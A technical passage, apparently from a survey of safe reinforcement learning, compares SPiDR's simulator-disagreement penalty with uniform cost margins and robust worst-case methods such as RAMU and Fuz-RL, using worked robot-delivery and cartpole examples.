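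SPiDR can penalize $v$ alone because of the assumed minimum spread. Let $w$ be the smallest average distance between the predicted next states and their mean. The mean of the squared distances is at least the square of the mean distance, so $v$ is at least $w^2$ in every state. If the constant terms add up to $B$, then $B \le (B/w^2)\,v$, and a $\lambda$ of

$$\lambda = \gamma L_C\Big(C_1 + \frac{B}{w^2}\Big)$$

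covers everything. The penalty is then at least $\lambda w^2$ at every step, so it contains a uniform margin of $\lambda w^2/(1-\gamma)$. In the sliding example, if the dry floor has the smallest spread anywhere, this hidden margin is 0.006 per step, or 0.6 in total at $\gamma = 0.99$. Raising $\lambda$ to enlarge the margin also multiplies the penalty on the wet tiles, whether or not the estimate there was already large enough.

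The theorem's constants make its bound too loose for practical use. $C_1$ is $2/w$, so it grows without limit as the minimum spread shrinks. The term $\sqrt{C_3/k}$ depends on the number of states, which the proof assumes is finite. By the proof's expressions, this term is larger than the greatest possible distance between two states unless $k$ exceeds eight times the number of states minus one. With the eight simulators that As and colleagues found sufficient in their experiments, the bound therefore gives no information about any environment with more than one state. A $\lambda$ large enough to cover the term would penalize every step as if the robot could end up in any state. The theorem gives a reason to expect error to grow with disagreement, but the safety of the trained robots depends on the choice of $\lambda$ and on testing.

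### Errors that all simulators share

If all the simulators predict the same next state, $v$ is zero, and so is the penalty $\lambda v$, however large $\lambda$ is. This happens wherever the randomized parameters don't affect the next state. For the cartpole, As and colleagues randomized only the motor's gear in training, but the test environment also changed the pole's length. The gear scales the motor's force, so all the training simulators should agree exactly when the action is zero. A pole of a different length still swings differently, so the model has an error there even though the penalty is zero. The assumption of a minimum spread rules out this case.

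The assumption about $\varepsilon$ fails in similar cases. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is infinite if reality can produce an outcome to which the simulators give zero probability. A slipping car is such an outcome when the simulators are deterministic and omit tyre slip. As and colleagues defend the minimum spread by arguing that real systems have process and sensor noise, but $v$ is calculated from simulated next states, so the simulators must include that noise.

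A designer who knows what the simulators omit can sometimes bound the effect of the omission separately. In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) trained a policy for a small four-rotor drone on a model in which the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly. On the full drone, a separate controller must produce that tilt. The paper proves a bound on how much this difference can lower the probability of staying safe. The bound grows with the initial tilt error and the total change in the commands, and shrinks when the controller tracks its target better. It is a single number for the whole flight, so it resembles a uniform margin more than a penalty on particular states.

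The variance can also be large where the model is right. It combines two sources of spread,

$$\operatorname{Var}(s') = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\operatorname{Var}(s' \mid i)\big]}_{\text{randomness within each simulator}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}[s' \mid i]\big)}_{\text{disagreement between simulators}},$$

and only the second reflects model uncertainty. If every simulator correctly predicts that people step out of doors at random, their sampled next states still differ, and the penalty rises near doors even though the expected cost already includes these people. This matters little for physics simulators that are nearly deterministic. For noisy ones, a designer could run each simulator several times from the same state and compare the averages.

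The charging-dock example shows that the combined variance can be misleading. All its simulators have identical probabilities, so they do not disagree. But the next state is random, and As and colleagues place the lobby at position 1 and the corridor at position 2, so the variance is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ for $a_1$ and $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ for $a_2$. With $\lambda = 3.6$, the simulated costs rise to about 6.26 for $a_1$ and exactly 5.4 for $a_2$, and the planner takes the safe action $a_2$. The penalty produces the right choice here only because of ordinary randomness, and it is larger for the safe action than for the unsafe one.

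### Tests on two robots

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, then ran each one on the real machine, for five trials on the remote-controlled race car and ten on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. SPiDR stayed within the budget on both robots, unlike ordinary domain randomization. The same pattern appeared when they repeated the Go1 comparison with a different learning algorithm. They used runs on the real robots to help select $\lambda$, so the results show that a suitable $\lambda$ exists but not that it can be derived from theory in advance.

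Caution did not reduce the car's reward. The policies trained without a penalty often overshot the goal and earned less than SPiDR's slower ones. On the Go1, reward fell by a similar amount with both methods when the policies moved from simulation to the robot.

The success on the car is surprising at first, because the training simulators all leave out tyre forces, so their predictions cannot differ over them. A likely explanation is that the throttle parameter, which As and colleagues did randomize, matters most when the car accelerates hard, which is also when tyres slip. Penalizing the disagreement this parameter causes would then slow the car where the omitted forces matter. It would not help when the car coasts across a slippery patch of floor. A plain penalty on speed might have worked just as well, but As and colleagues did not report testing one.

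As and colleagues also ran RAMU, a worst-case method by Queeney and Benosman, with its default settings on the Go1. The robot followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of the trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed all of them. They attribute this mainly to RAMU's training in a single simulator without domain randomization, and they suggest that combining RAMU with domain randomization might transfer better. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of the penalty and of training in varied simulators, so it is weak evidence on whether worst-case planning is worse than a variance penalty.

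### Tests in simulation

Six more comparisons used a second simulator in place of the real world. In each, the test environment differed from the training simulators in a property that stayed fixed throughout training.

| Task | Randomized in training | Changed only in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | motor gear | pole length |
| Two-legged walker | motor gear | torso length |
| Four-legged runner | lift and extension gears | torso density, friction, yaw gear |
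| Humanoid | hip gears | friction, knee gear |
| Point robot among hazards | motor gears | damping, mass |
| Race car | throttle | tyre forces, detailed motor |

SPiDR met the budget on all six tasks, with five random seeds per task. Domain randomization without a penalty and training in a single simulator both failed on all six. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the first four tasks, but on the race car SPiDR was the only method that met the budget.

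As and colleagues then checked whether the penalty was large enough by comparing the average of $\lambda v$ over the states the policy visits with the gap between test and training cost. The penalty exceeded the gap on every task, narrowly on the humanoid task and by more on the others. This suggests that the penalty is large enough on average, but not that it is added in the right states, because a constant penalty with the same average would also pass. As and colleagues compared SPiDR with the alternative of lowering the budget only on the real car.

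The number of simulators in the ensemble ranged from 1 to 128 in tests on the walker, the four-legged runner and the humanoid. A single simulator has no variance, so that setting is plain domain randomization. With 8 or more, the policies stayed within the budget on all three tasks, and adding more had little effect on reward. With up to 32 simulators, training took only slightly longer than without the penalty.

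Wendl and colleagues have since used SPiDR to train the initial safe policies for their simulated tasks. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) lists SPiDR among methods that achieve reliability through overly conservative policies. This criticism is reasonable when the randomized ranges are wide, because $v$ then grows even if the real robot lies near the middle of the range. Han and Feng's method uses the robot's recent experience to estimate which environment it is in, and becomes less conservative as the estimate improves. It therefore needs some data from the real robot, whereas SPiDR has to be safe from the first run.

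As and colleagues also mapped the disagreement $v$ over the states of the cartpole, which must swing its pole up and balance it. Disagreement grows with the size of the action, and for any nonzero action it peaks when the pole is nearly upright. They think it makes sense to penalize these states because the upright position is unstable and small disturbances there lead to very different outcomes. But the task requires the pole to be upright, and its cost depends on the cart's position on the track. In the middle of the track, a wrong prediction of the pole's angle changes the future cost very little. The penalty is still the same as for an equal error near the end of the track, because $v$ measures only the distance between predicted states and $\lambda$ is the same everywhere. The cartpole is not among the four tasks that As and colleagues single out for reward close to the optimum, and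 this may be partly because the penalty peaks at the goal.

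## The two compared on one worked problem

For a fair comparison, suppose both methods have the same estimate of the model's errors, given as a penalty $u(s,a)$ for every state and action. The state-dependent method uses all these penalties, while the uniform method uses only the largest, $u_{\max}$, which gives a margin of $m = u_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

### Any policy that fits the margin fits the penalty

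No step adds more than $u_{\max}$, and the discounts sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the total penalty $U(\pi)$ that a policy collects is never more than $m$. Take any policy that meets the lower budget, so that $J_c(\pi,\hat p) \le d-m$. Its penalized cost is

$$J_c(\pi,\hat p)+U(\pi)\;\le\;(d-m)+m\;=\;d,$$

so it meets the state-dependent constraint as well. With the penalty, the planner can choose any policy that the margin allows and possibly others, so the best one has at least as much predicted reward. The proof works for any margin at least as large as the highest $U(\pi)$. A designer could therefore calculate a smaller margin from the same $u$, by finding the policy that collects the most penalty, and still do no better than with the penalty itself.

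This follows from arithmetic alone, even if $u$ has nothing to do with the model's real errors. The safety of the additional policies depends on $u$ being valid, which means that $u(s,a) \ge \gamma e(s,a)$ everywhere and for every policy the planner might choose. Ma and colleagues proved that, in that case, every policy within the penalized budget is safe in reality. If $u$ is too small in some states, the additional policies can include unsafe ones. A margin is less sensitive to such mistakes because it only has to cover the largest cost gap, so $u$ can be wrong in most states as long as its maximum is large enough.

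The result also concerns only predicted reward, which neither method corrects for model error.

### Three routes

Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 10 and three possible routes. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and all costs are discounted totals for a whole trip. A route's largest underestimate is the most by which its real cost can exceed the model's prediction. The smallest valid penalty adds exactly this amount to the prediction.

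| Route | Cost in the model | Largest underestimate | Worst real cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Mapped | 6 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Unmapped | 5 | 8 | 13 | 10 |

The robot may pick its route at random at the start of each trip, since the budget limits the expected cost.

With the state-dependent penalty, the planner uses the worst real costs of 2, 7 and 13. Using only the mapped route leaves 3 units of the budget unused. Moving a trip from the mapped to the unmapped route adds 6 to its cost, so the planner can move half of the trips. The expected cost is $\frac12\times 7+\frac12\times 13=10$, and the reward is 9. No other mix does better. Combining the slow and unmapped routes, for example, gives a reward of at most 7.8.

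A uniform margin must be 8 to cover every route, which leaves a limit of 2 on the cost in the model. In the model, the unmapped route has a cost of 5 and the mapped one a cost of 6. The unmapped route also earns more reward, so the planner does not use the mapped route. It sends the robot along the unmapped route on a quarter of trips and along the slow route on the rest. The cost in the model is $\frac34\times 1+\frac14\times 5=2$ and the reward is 4. The worst real cost is 4.75, so more than half of the budget is unused.

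Suppose instead that the designer knows the worst real costs and picks the smallest safe margin. The planner still mixes only the slow and unmapped routes. If it takes the unmapped route on a share $q$ of the trips, the worst real cost is $2+11q$, which reaches 10 at $q = 8/11$. The cost in the model is then about 3.9, so the margin is about 6.1, and the reward is about 7.8. This is nearly double what the margin of 8 earns, but less than the 8 that the robot would earn by always taking the mapped route, which the planner doesn't choose at any margin.

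The tuned margin earns less than the penalty because the model's errors change the ranking of the routes. If the mapped route cost 3 in the model instead of 6, and nothing else changed, a margin of about 5.7 would match the penalty exactly. Both would send the robot along the unmapped route on two thirds of its trips and the mapped route on the rest, for a reward of about 9.3. A margin of 8 would still earn only 5. So the penalty always beats a margin set for the worst case here, but it beats a well-tuned margin only if the model makes a badly predicted route look like a better trade-off between reward and cost than a well-predicted one.

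The difference is larger if the robot must use the same route on every trip. With the penalty, the planner then chooses the mapped route, for a reward of 8. With a margin of 5 or less, it can take the unmapped route, which is unsafe. With a larger margin, it can take only the slow route, for a reward of 2.

Ma and colleagues give two formulas for turning the solution of their linear programme into a policy. One picks each action with probability proportional to its occupancy, and the other always picks the action with the largest occupancy. Ma and colleagues call the two equivalent if the optimal policy is unique, but in this example the optimal policy is unique and random, so the formulas give different policies. With a budget of 11, the optimal policy uses the unmapped route on two thirds of trips. A robot that always chose the most frequent route would take the unmapped route every time,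 at a cost of up to 13.

### A penalty that is valid but too large

The proof compares a penalty with a margin calculated from the same bound, and real bounds are rarely tight. Suppose the designer's bound is five times the largest underestimate on every route. The penalized costs become 6, 11 and 45. The planner's best policy then takes the mapped route on 80% of trips and the slow route on the rest, for a reward of 6.8, which is less than the 7.8 from the margin tuned with hindsight. The penalty does worse than that margin once the bound is a little over four times the true errors.

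A margin calculated from the same loose bound would be 40, and no policy could meet the remaining budget. The margin rules out every policy once the bound is more than 12.5% too large, while the penalty still allows one until the bound is nine times too large. The state-dependent method therefore tolerates much looser bounds, as long as both methods have to use loose bounds.

In practice, designers tune both the penalty and the margin, and the proof doesn't cover that case. Ma et al. and As et al., for example, tuned their penalties. As et al. acknowledge that any cost penalty shrinks the set of allowed policies and can keep the agent out of rewarding regions that are safe but uncertain in simulation.

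### When the estimate misses the worst error

Suppose the estimator gives 2 for the unmapped route instead of 8, and is right about the other two. The penalized costs are 2, 7 and 7. The unmapped route is within the budget of 10 and has the highest reward, so the planner takes it on every trip, and the real cost can reach 13. A uniform margin of 8 is still safe and gives the same mix and reward of 4 as before.

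The uniform margin is safe here only because the designer got the figure of 8 from a source that doesn't depend on the estimator, such as the costs measured on earlier robots. If the designer had used the estimator's largest value, the margin would have been 2 and the limit 8. The planner would then also have taken the unmapped route every time, and uniform pessimism would have had no advantage.

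A designer with such information can also combine the methods by keeping the penalty and lowering the budget by a fixed amount, called a floor here because it is the least that any policy must allow for model error. The bound on the simulator's error from As and colleagues has this form. With the faulty estimate, a floor of about 4.4 restores safety. This leaves a budget of 5.6 for routes with penalized costs of 2, 7 and 7, and the planner again uses the unmapped route on about 8 trips in 11, for a reward of about 7.8. It still does not use the mapped route, which has the same penalized cost as the unmapped one and a lower reward, because a floor raises both costs equally.

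Another repair is to multiply all the penalties by a constant. The table gives the smallest floor and multiplier that each make the planner's choice safe, for different estimates of the error on the unmapped route. Finding these values requires knowing the true errors, so the rewards are the best each repair can achieve.

| Estimate for the unmapped route (true value 8) | Floor needed | Reward with floor | Multiplier needed | Reward with multiplier |
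|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 7.8 | none works | – |
| 2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 8 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

An estimate of 2 is a quarter of the true value but twice the estimate for the other routes. Multiplying by 3 widens the difference enough to make the mapped route worthwhile, which restores the full reward of 9. A floor can't widen the difference, so it restores the mapped route only if the estimate for the unmapped route is already above about 3.7.

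If the estimate is zero, which can happen when all the simulators share an error, no multiplier helps. A large one makes matters worse by raising the penalties on the slow and mapped routes until only the unmapped route meets the safety constraint. A floor still works, but it reduces the reward. A multiplier therefore suits an estimator that ranks the routes correctly but gives values that are too small, and a floor protects against errors that the estimator can't detect.

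### The charging dock again

In the charging-dock example from *SPiDR*, lowering the budget by 0.9 works exactly as well as the penalty, because the simulator's error is the same for both actions. So the example gives no reason to prefer a state-dependent penalty to a margin.

The two methods give different results if the simulator is wrong only about $a_1$, so that the real costs are 6.3 for $a_1$ and 4.5 for $a_2$, with the budget still at 5.4. A penalty of 0.9 on $a_1$ alone lets the planner choose each action half of the time. The real cost is then 5.4, and so is the real reward, because reward equals cost in this example. Lowering the budget by 0.9 instead allows only $a_2$, for a reward of 4.5. Lowering it by 0.45 would give the same result as the penalty, since the error does not change the order of the two actions.

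### A parallel in offline learning

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) makes a similar comparison for offline reinforcement learning without a cost budget. Its uncertainty-aware algorithms reduce the value of each step by $\alpha$ times an upper bound on the error there, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Its proximal algorithms, like many practical methods of the time, instead penalize a policy for departing from the one that collected the data.

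The uniform (proximal) penalty can be derived from the state-dependent one. The uncertainty about a policy's value equals the uncertainty about the data-collecting policy's value, plus a correction for the states where the two policies act differently. This correction contains the error bound for individual states and actions. Replacing that bound with the largest possible error, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, gives a penalty proportional to the distance between the two policies' action probabilities.

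A proximal algorithm is an uncertainty-aware one with a constant error bound. Buckman and colleagues point out that this constant is valid but can't distinguish well-known states from unknown ones, and that it doesn't shrink as data accumulate. Any tighter valid bound gives a better guarantee, so they conclude that uncertainty-aware algorithms are "strictly better". A similar argument applies against a uniform margin, which also replaces a bound that varies by state with its maximum.

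The proximal penalty, however, differs from a uniform margin because it is zero for a policy that copies the data and grows as the policy departs from the data. In Buckman and colleagues' setting, subtracting a constant from every reward would not change which policy is chosen, because it would lower the value of all policies equally. They therefore drop the data-collecting policy's own uncertainty from the penalty. With a cost budget, such a constant does matter, because it tightens the limit. The closest counterpart of the proximal penalty in safe reinforcement learning would be a penalty for departing from a strictly safe baseline policy.

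Their comparison is also between guarantees, which bound how much reward an algorithm can lose in the worst case. A better bound doesn't ensure a better result on every problem. The set inclusion at the start of this section is stronger in that respect because it holds for each problem separately, although only for predicted reward. However, an invalid error bound has worse consequences in safe reinforcement learning. It lowers the agent's reward in their setting, but it can lead to harm when there is a budget. They state this difference in aims themselves.

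The analogy holds better for the effect of more data. A proximal algorithm may never reach the best policy, even with unlimited data, because its penalty remains after the model has become exact. A fixed margin has the same fault. Buckman and colleagues consider shrinking the penalty as the dataset grows. They argue, however, that a principled schedule would need an estimate of the uncertainty, which the agent might as well use directly. This objection is weaker for a margin, because a designer who can measure the robot's real cost can lower the margin without knowing where the model errs, whereas their agent is not allowed to test anything in the real environment.

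Their experiments support the theory where they could run both kinds of algorithm. In random 8-by-8 grid worlds, averaged over 1,000 trials, the uncertainty-aware algorithm did best overall. The proximal algorithm did somewhat better than copying the data but did not reach the optimum as the dataset grew to 200,000 samples. However, they folded the constants of both penalties into $\alpha$ and set it to 1 after a manual search. The uncertainty penalty was then apparently $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an action tried $n$ times, whereas their bound requires about $215/\sqrt{n}$ for a 5% chance of failure. Like Ma and colleagues' grid-world experiments, this one did not test the valid bound.

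With neural networks they tested only proximal pessimism, on four simplified Atari games, because they knew of no valid error bound for networks other than a constant one. They consider the ensembles used in *MOPO* poorly justified in theory. In one game, Freeway, the proximal algorithm barely improved on copying the data, while an algorithm with no pessimism was nearly optimal on some of the datasets. So for neural networks, the claim that uncertainty-aware penalties are strictly better depends on an error bound that nobody had in 2020.

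Even a valid penalty for each state and action can be larger than necessary. Buckman and colleagues describe a single state with two actions, each tried twice. The bound on the error of a policy that picks one of them with probability $\xi$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\xi^2/2+(1-\xi)^2/2}$. This is 0.71 for either action alone and 0.5 for an equal mix, because independent errors partly cancel. Averaging separate penalties for the two actions would give 0.71 for the mix as well. The tighter bound has to hold for every mixture under consideration, which makes its constant somewhat larger. Buckman and colleagues suggest that bounding a policy's error over many steps at once would be tighter still. However, standard planning algorithms rely on improvements in one state also improving the policy overall in order to converge, and this might no longer hold with such a bound.

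## Worst-case models: one radius or many

SPiDR's penalty measures how far the simulators' predictions differ, but not how much harm the difference could cause. A robust CMDP takes the harm into account. The designer specifies an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$, the collection of transition models considered plausible, and the policy must meet the budget under every one of them:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{p\in\mathcal P} J_r(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p\in\mathcal P} J_c(\pi,p)\le d.$$

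If the set contains the real model $p^*$, every policy that meets the constraint is safe. This version also uses the worst-case reward, which neither the budget margin nor the cost penalty does.

### Radius and rectangularity

Designers usually build the set from balls around the model's predictions. For each state and action, the ball contains every next-state distribution within a distance $\rho$ of $\hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)$, and $\rho$ is the radius. The set is rectangular if the worst case can take any distribution from each ball, whatever it takes from the others. The worst-case future cost $W$ of a policy then obeys an equation much like the ordinary one,

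$$W(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}W(s')\Big],$$

and a planner can solve it by applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, shows how rectangularity lets classical algorithms of this kind compute optimal policies efficiently when there is no separate constraint.

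Compared with planning in $\hat p$ alone, the equation adds a penalty of

$$u(s,a)=\gamma\Big(\max_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\mathbb E_{s'\sim p}W(s')-\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat p}W(s')\Big)$$

to each step. By the cost-gap identity, with the worst-case model in place of the real one, these penalties add up to exactly the difference between the worst-case cost and the predicted cost. A robust constraint is therefore a form of state-dependent pessimism. Unlike SPiDR's penalty, it changes with the policy, because $W$ does.

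Choosing the worst model separately in each state can make the planner too cautious. Suppose the delivery robot's motor may be stronger or weaker than the model assumes. A strong motor makes the robot overshoot a corner, and a weak one makes it stall in a doorway, each at a cost of 3. No motor does both, so the worst real cost is 3. A rectangular set allows a strong motor at the corner and a weak one in the doorway, so its worst-case cost is 6.

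Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, describe two weaker conditions introduced to reduce this overcaution. Under s-rectangularity, the worst case is still chosen separately for each state, but jointly for all actions in that state. Under r-rectangularity, all transitions share $r$ factors, and the worst case is a choice of distribution for each factor. Both conditions keep the computation efficient when the problem has no constraints.

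A short list of complete models would rule out the impossible motor. The planner can easily find a policy's worst-case cost by evaluating the policy in each model. But Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal policy for such a list is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all cases in a reasonable time as the problems grow. Assuming rectangularity may therefore be justified, even though it adds some caution.

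### What a single radius adds

A uniform radius is not a uniform penalty. The contamination model shows this most simply. It assumes that with probability $R$ the model's prediction fails and the robot may land in any state at all. The worst case is then the state with the highest future cost, so the future cost rises by

$$R\times(\text{maximum future cost}-\text{expected future cost}).$$

Let $R=0.1$ and the maximum future cost be 10. Before discounting, the penalty adds 0.9 to a state-action pair with an expected future cost of 1, but only 0.2 to one with an expected future cost of 8. The penalty is largest where the expected cost is lowest, because a model error there could raise the cost the most. It doesn't depend on how reliable the model is for each pair, since $R$ is the same everywhere.

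The order of the two pairs does not change either. Their future costs become 1.9 and 8.2. For a whole policy, suppose some state has the maximum future cost $M$ whatever the robot does, like the crowded lobby in the charging-dock example. Repeated substitution then gives

$$\max_{p\in\mathcal P}J_c(\pi,p)=\mathbb E_{\pi,\hat p}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(\gamma(1-R)\big)^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\frac{\gamma R M}{1-\gamma(1-R)}.$$

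The last term is the same for every policy, so it acts as a budget margin. The rest is the predicted cost with a smaller discount factor. With $\gamma=0.9$, $R=0.1$ and $M=10$, the margin is about 4.7 and the discount factor falls to 0.81. Uniform contamination can change which policy is best by reducing the weight of distant costs, but it does not steer the robot away from places where the model is inaccurate.

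In the charging dock example, a policy can meet the budget when each state has its own radius, but not when all states share one. The simulator misplaces a tenth of the probability, but only at the dock. With a total variation radius of 0.1 at the dock and zero elsewhere, the worst-case costs are 6.3 for $a_1$ and 5.4 for $a_2$. The budget is 5.4, so the planner correctly takes $a_2$. With a radius of 0.1 everywhere, the worst case also includes a 10% chance per step of slipping from the empty corridor into the lobby. This raises the corridor's future cost from 0 to about 4.7 and the worst-case costs of the two actions to about 7.6 and 7.1, so no policy meets the budget. The penalty is about 0.47 per step at the dock and in the corridor, and zero in the lobby, where nothing can get worse.

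With the Wasserstein distance, a uniform radius can come close to a uniform penalty. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, show that for a small enough radius $\rho$, the worst-case loss is the expected loss plus $\rho$ times the steepest rise in loss per unit of distance. Neither factor depends on the current state or action. The formula is exact only if the model gives enough probability to the place where the steepest rise begins; otherwise it is an upper bound.

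They chose this distance because a ball based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence excludes every outcome to which the model assigns zero probability. In their test, they raised the loss from a disaster with zero predicted probability from 50 to 1,000. The worst case over the Kullback–Leibler ball didn't change, while the worst case over the Wasserstein ball rose by 807.5. A fixed Wasserstein radius can therefore cover errors that a penalty on simulator disagreement would miss, if the radius is large enough.

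### Radii from data and from beliefs

A fixed radius $\rho$, like a fixed margin, does not shrink as data accumulate. This is appropriate if $\rho$ represents a lasting difference between the simulator and reality, but not if it represents a lack of data.

CAP's visit-count bound, which was $8.9/\sqrt n$ in the grid worlds, can serve as a radius that shrinks with more visits to a state-action pair. The radius falls to 0.1 after about 7,900 visits. The next table uses invented contamination weights, again with a maximum future cost of 10, to show how a varying radius can reverse the penalties.

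| Place | Expected future cost | Added with $R=0.1$ everywhere | Weight set by reliability | Added with that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mapped corridor | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Wet tiles by the entrance | 8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The varying weights combine how unreliable the model is in each place with how much an error there could cost.

Ganguly and Křetínský let the radius depend on the agent's beliefs instead. The environment has one of several hidden types, such as calm or windy, and the agent updates the probability of each type as it observes the weather. The radius is $\beta$ times the entropy of these probabilities, so it is largest when all types seem equally likely and zero when the agent is certain. In a five-state corridor, the agent lost 8.4 in value relative to one that knows the type when the probabilities were equal, and 4.4 when it was 95% confident. The method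 maximizes reward without a separate cost budget.

At any given belief, the radius is the same for every state and action, and one of their own examples shows the drawback. A robot can sprint or crawl across a bridge. Sprinting has a net value of 99 if the bridge is sound and −1,001 if it is not, while crawling is always safe and has a value of 80. If the robot believes that the bridge is sound with probability $\alpha$, and $H$ is the entropy of this belief, the worst-case values are

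$$1100\alpha-1001-1100\,\beta H \;\text{ for sprinting},\qquad 80-1100\,\beta H \;\text{ for crawling},$$

as long as the radius is not so large that a fall becomes certain. The entropy terms cancel. The robot sprints once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.983, and Ganguly and Křetínský point out that this threshold does not depend on $\beta$. But then a robot with $\beta=0$, which has no pessimism at all, switches at the same point.

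The cancellation occurs because the radius also applies to crawling, which is safe on either type of bridge. If crawling had a radius of zero and $\beta$ were 1, the robot would sprint only when it was about 99.8% sure. A radius based on beliefs therefore needs to measure how much the types disagree about each action, not just how undecided the agent is. Even then, the radius would shrink to zero if the agent became certain of one type when the real environment matched none of them.

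### Weighting the models: RAMU and Fuz-RL

RAMU, which often failed on the four-legged robot, replaces the single worst model with a weighted average. For each state and action, it estimates the future reward and cost under each model in a distribution and gives more weight to the unfavourable ones. The weighting rule, called a risk measure, is the same in all states. For their tests in *Fuz-RL*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a rule called the Wang transform, with a strength of 0.75, for both reward and cost.

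At that strength, the worst tenth of the models gets about 30% of the weight, and the worst half about 77%. If the future costs under the different models follow a normal distribution, the risk measure equals their mean plus 0.75 standard deviations. RAMU's risk measure is fixed, but the cost it adds depends on how much future cost differs between the models. On the cartpole, this would make RAMU less sensitive than SPiDR to differences in the predicted pole angle in the middle of the track, where the angle hardly affects the cost. If all the models share the same error, RAMU adds no cost for it.

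Wan and colleagues' method, Fuz-RL, learns its weights. After each step, it adds random noise of $K$ different sizes to the state the agent has reached, five times for each size. The critic estimates the future reward and cost from each perturbed state, and the algorithm averages these estimates within each noise level. A small neural network takes the state as input and outputs a weight $g_k$ for each level. The algorithm then sorts the $K$ averages and combines them with a formula called the Choquet integral. This formula can give a group of levels more weight than the sum of its members' weights, because several disturbances together may do more harm than their separate effects suggest.

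Fuz-RL's weights vary by state because the network computes them from the state, although Wan and colleagues also call them "globally learned". An action affects the weights only through the state it leads to. The noise sizes, and therefore the radii, are the same in every state.

As described, however, the algorithm loses the interaction between levels. The strength of the interaction is the number $x$ that solves $\prod_k(1+x g_k)=1+x$. The network's last step, a softmax, makes the weights sum to 1, and then the only permissible solution is $x=0$, apart from tiny numerical corrections. The Choquet integral reduces to an ordinary weighted average, and sorting has no effect. (One of the proofs mentions a sigmoid in place of the softmax, which would allow interaction, so the code may differ from the description.)

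Training doesn't make the average pessimistic either, because it adjusts the weights to predict the returns the agent obtained. Wan and colleagues prove that Fuz-RL is equivalent to a robust CMDP if the range of distributions allowed by the weights includes the worst cases. An ordinary weighted average allows only one distribution, so it meets this condition only if it puts all its weight on the worst case for both reward and cost. The theorem therefore does not explain the algorithm's results.

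Wan and colleagues added Fuz-RL to three existing safe algorithms and tested them on four tasks with a cartpole and a small drone, under noise in the observations, the actions or the physical parameters. The rate of constraint violations fell in 29 of the 36 comparisons with the unmodified algorithms, stayed the same in 5 and rose in 2. Average return rose in 31. The best settings used 5 to 15 noise levels. Some agents were still far from safe. On the drone's tracking task with disturbed actions, the violation rate of one algorithm fell only from 0.81 to 0.64.

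Fuz-RL earned more reward than RAMU in 30 of 36 comparisons. Its violation rate was lower in 16, higher in 17 and tied in three, so the two methods were about equally safe. Wan and colleagues report a lower rate in 52.8% of comparisons, but that figure includes the ties. In a simpler task with a moving point, they compared Fuz-RL with full worst-case planning, which confined the point to 23.6% of the permitted states. Fuz-RL earned 2.17 times as much reward, with a safety rate of 97%. Worst-case planning can evidently be too cautious, but here part of the extra reward came with some loss of safety.

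### Two worst cases at once

Reward and cost can have different worst-case models, even when reward equals cost on every path. The following example restates one from *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) in terms of costs. A robot first enters either a busy street, where it makes one delivery and has one collision, or a quiet street, where nothing happens. It then reaches a square and chooses between waiting and making one more delivery, with one more collision. The collision budget is 1. The model gives the busy street a probability of 0.5, but the real probability may be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

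The worst-case probability for the cost is 0.6, so a robot that ignores where it has been can deliver in the square with a probability of at most 0.4. For the reward, the worst case is 0.4, so the guaranteed reward is $0.4+0.4=0.8$. A robot that remembers its first street can wait if that street was busy and deliver if it was quiet, which gives a reward of 1 at a cost of 1 whatever the probability is. Although a policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal in an ordinary CMDP, the best policy in a robust CMDP may also need to depend on how much of the budget remains.

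The usual solvers also fail when the reward and the cost have different worst-case models. With one model, the reward minus $\nu$ times the cost is linear in the occupancy, so strong duality holds, and choosing the best multiplier $\nu$ gives the same optimal value as enforcing the constraint directly. With separate worst cases, the reward comes from the occupancy in one model and the cost from the occupancy in another, so this argument fails. A penalty $u(s,a)$ fixed in advance avoids this difficulty because the planner still solves an ordinary CMDP with one model $\hat p$ and costs $c+u$.

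*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state counterexample to strong duality in which the policy must earn a minimum amount of a second reward. The paper reports a gap of 21/22 for a minimum of 1, but no policy in the example can meet that minimum, because the most any can earn is 2/9. With a minimum of 0.1, the paper's formulas give 1.727 for the best policy and 1.755 for the dual problem, so a small gap remains. This gap disappears if the agent may choose at random between two fixed policies before each episode, because such a mixture achieves 1.755. The counterexample therefore applies to agents that must use one policy throughout.

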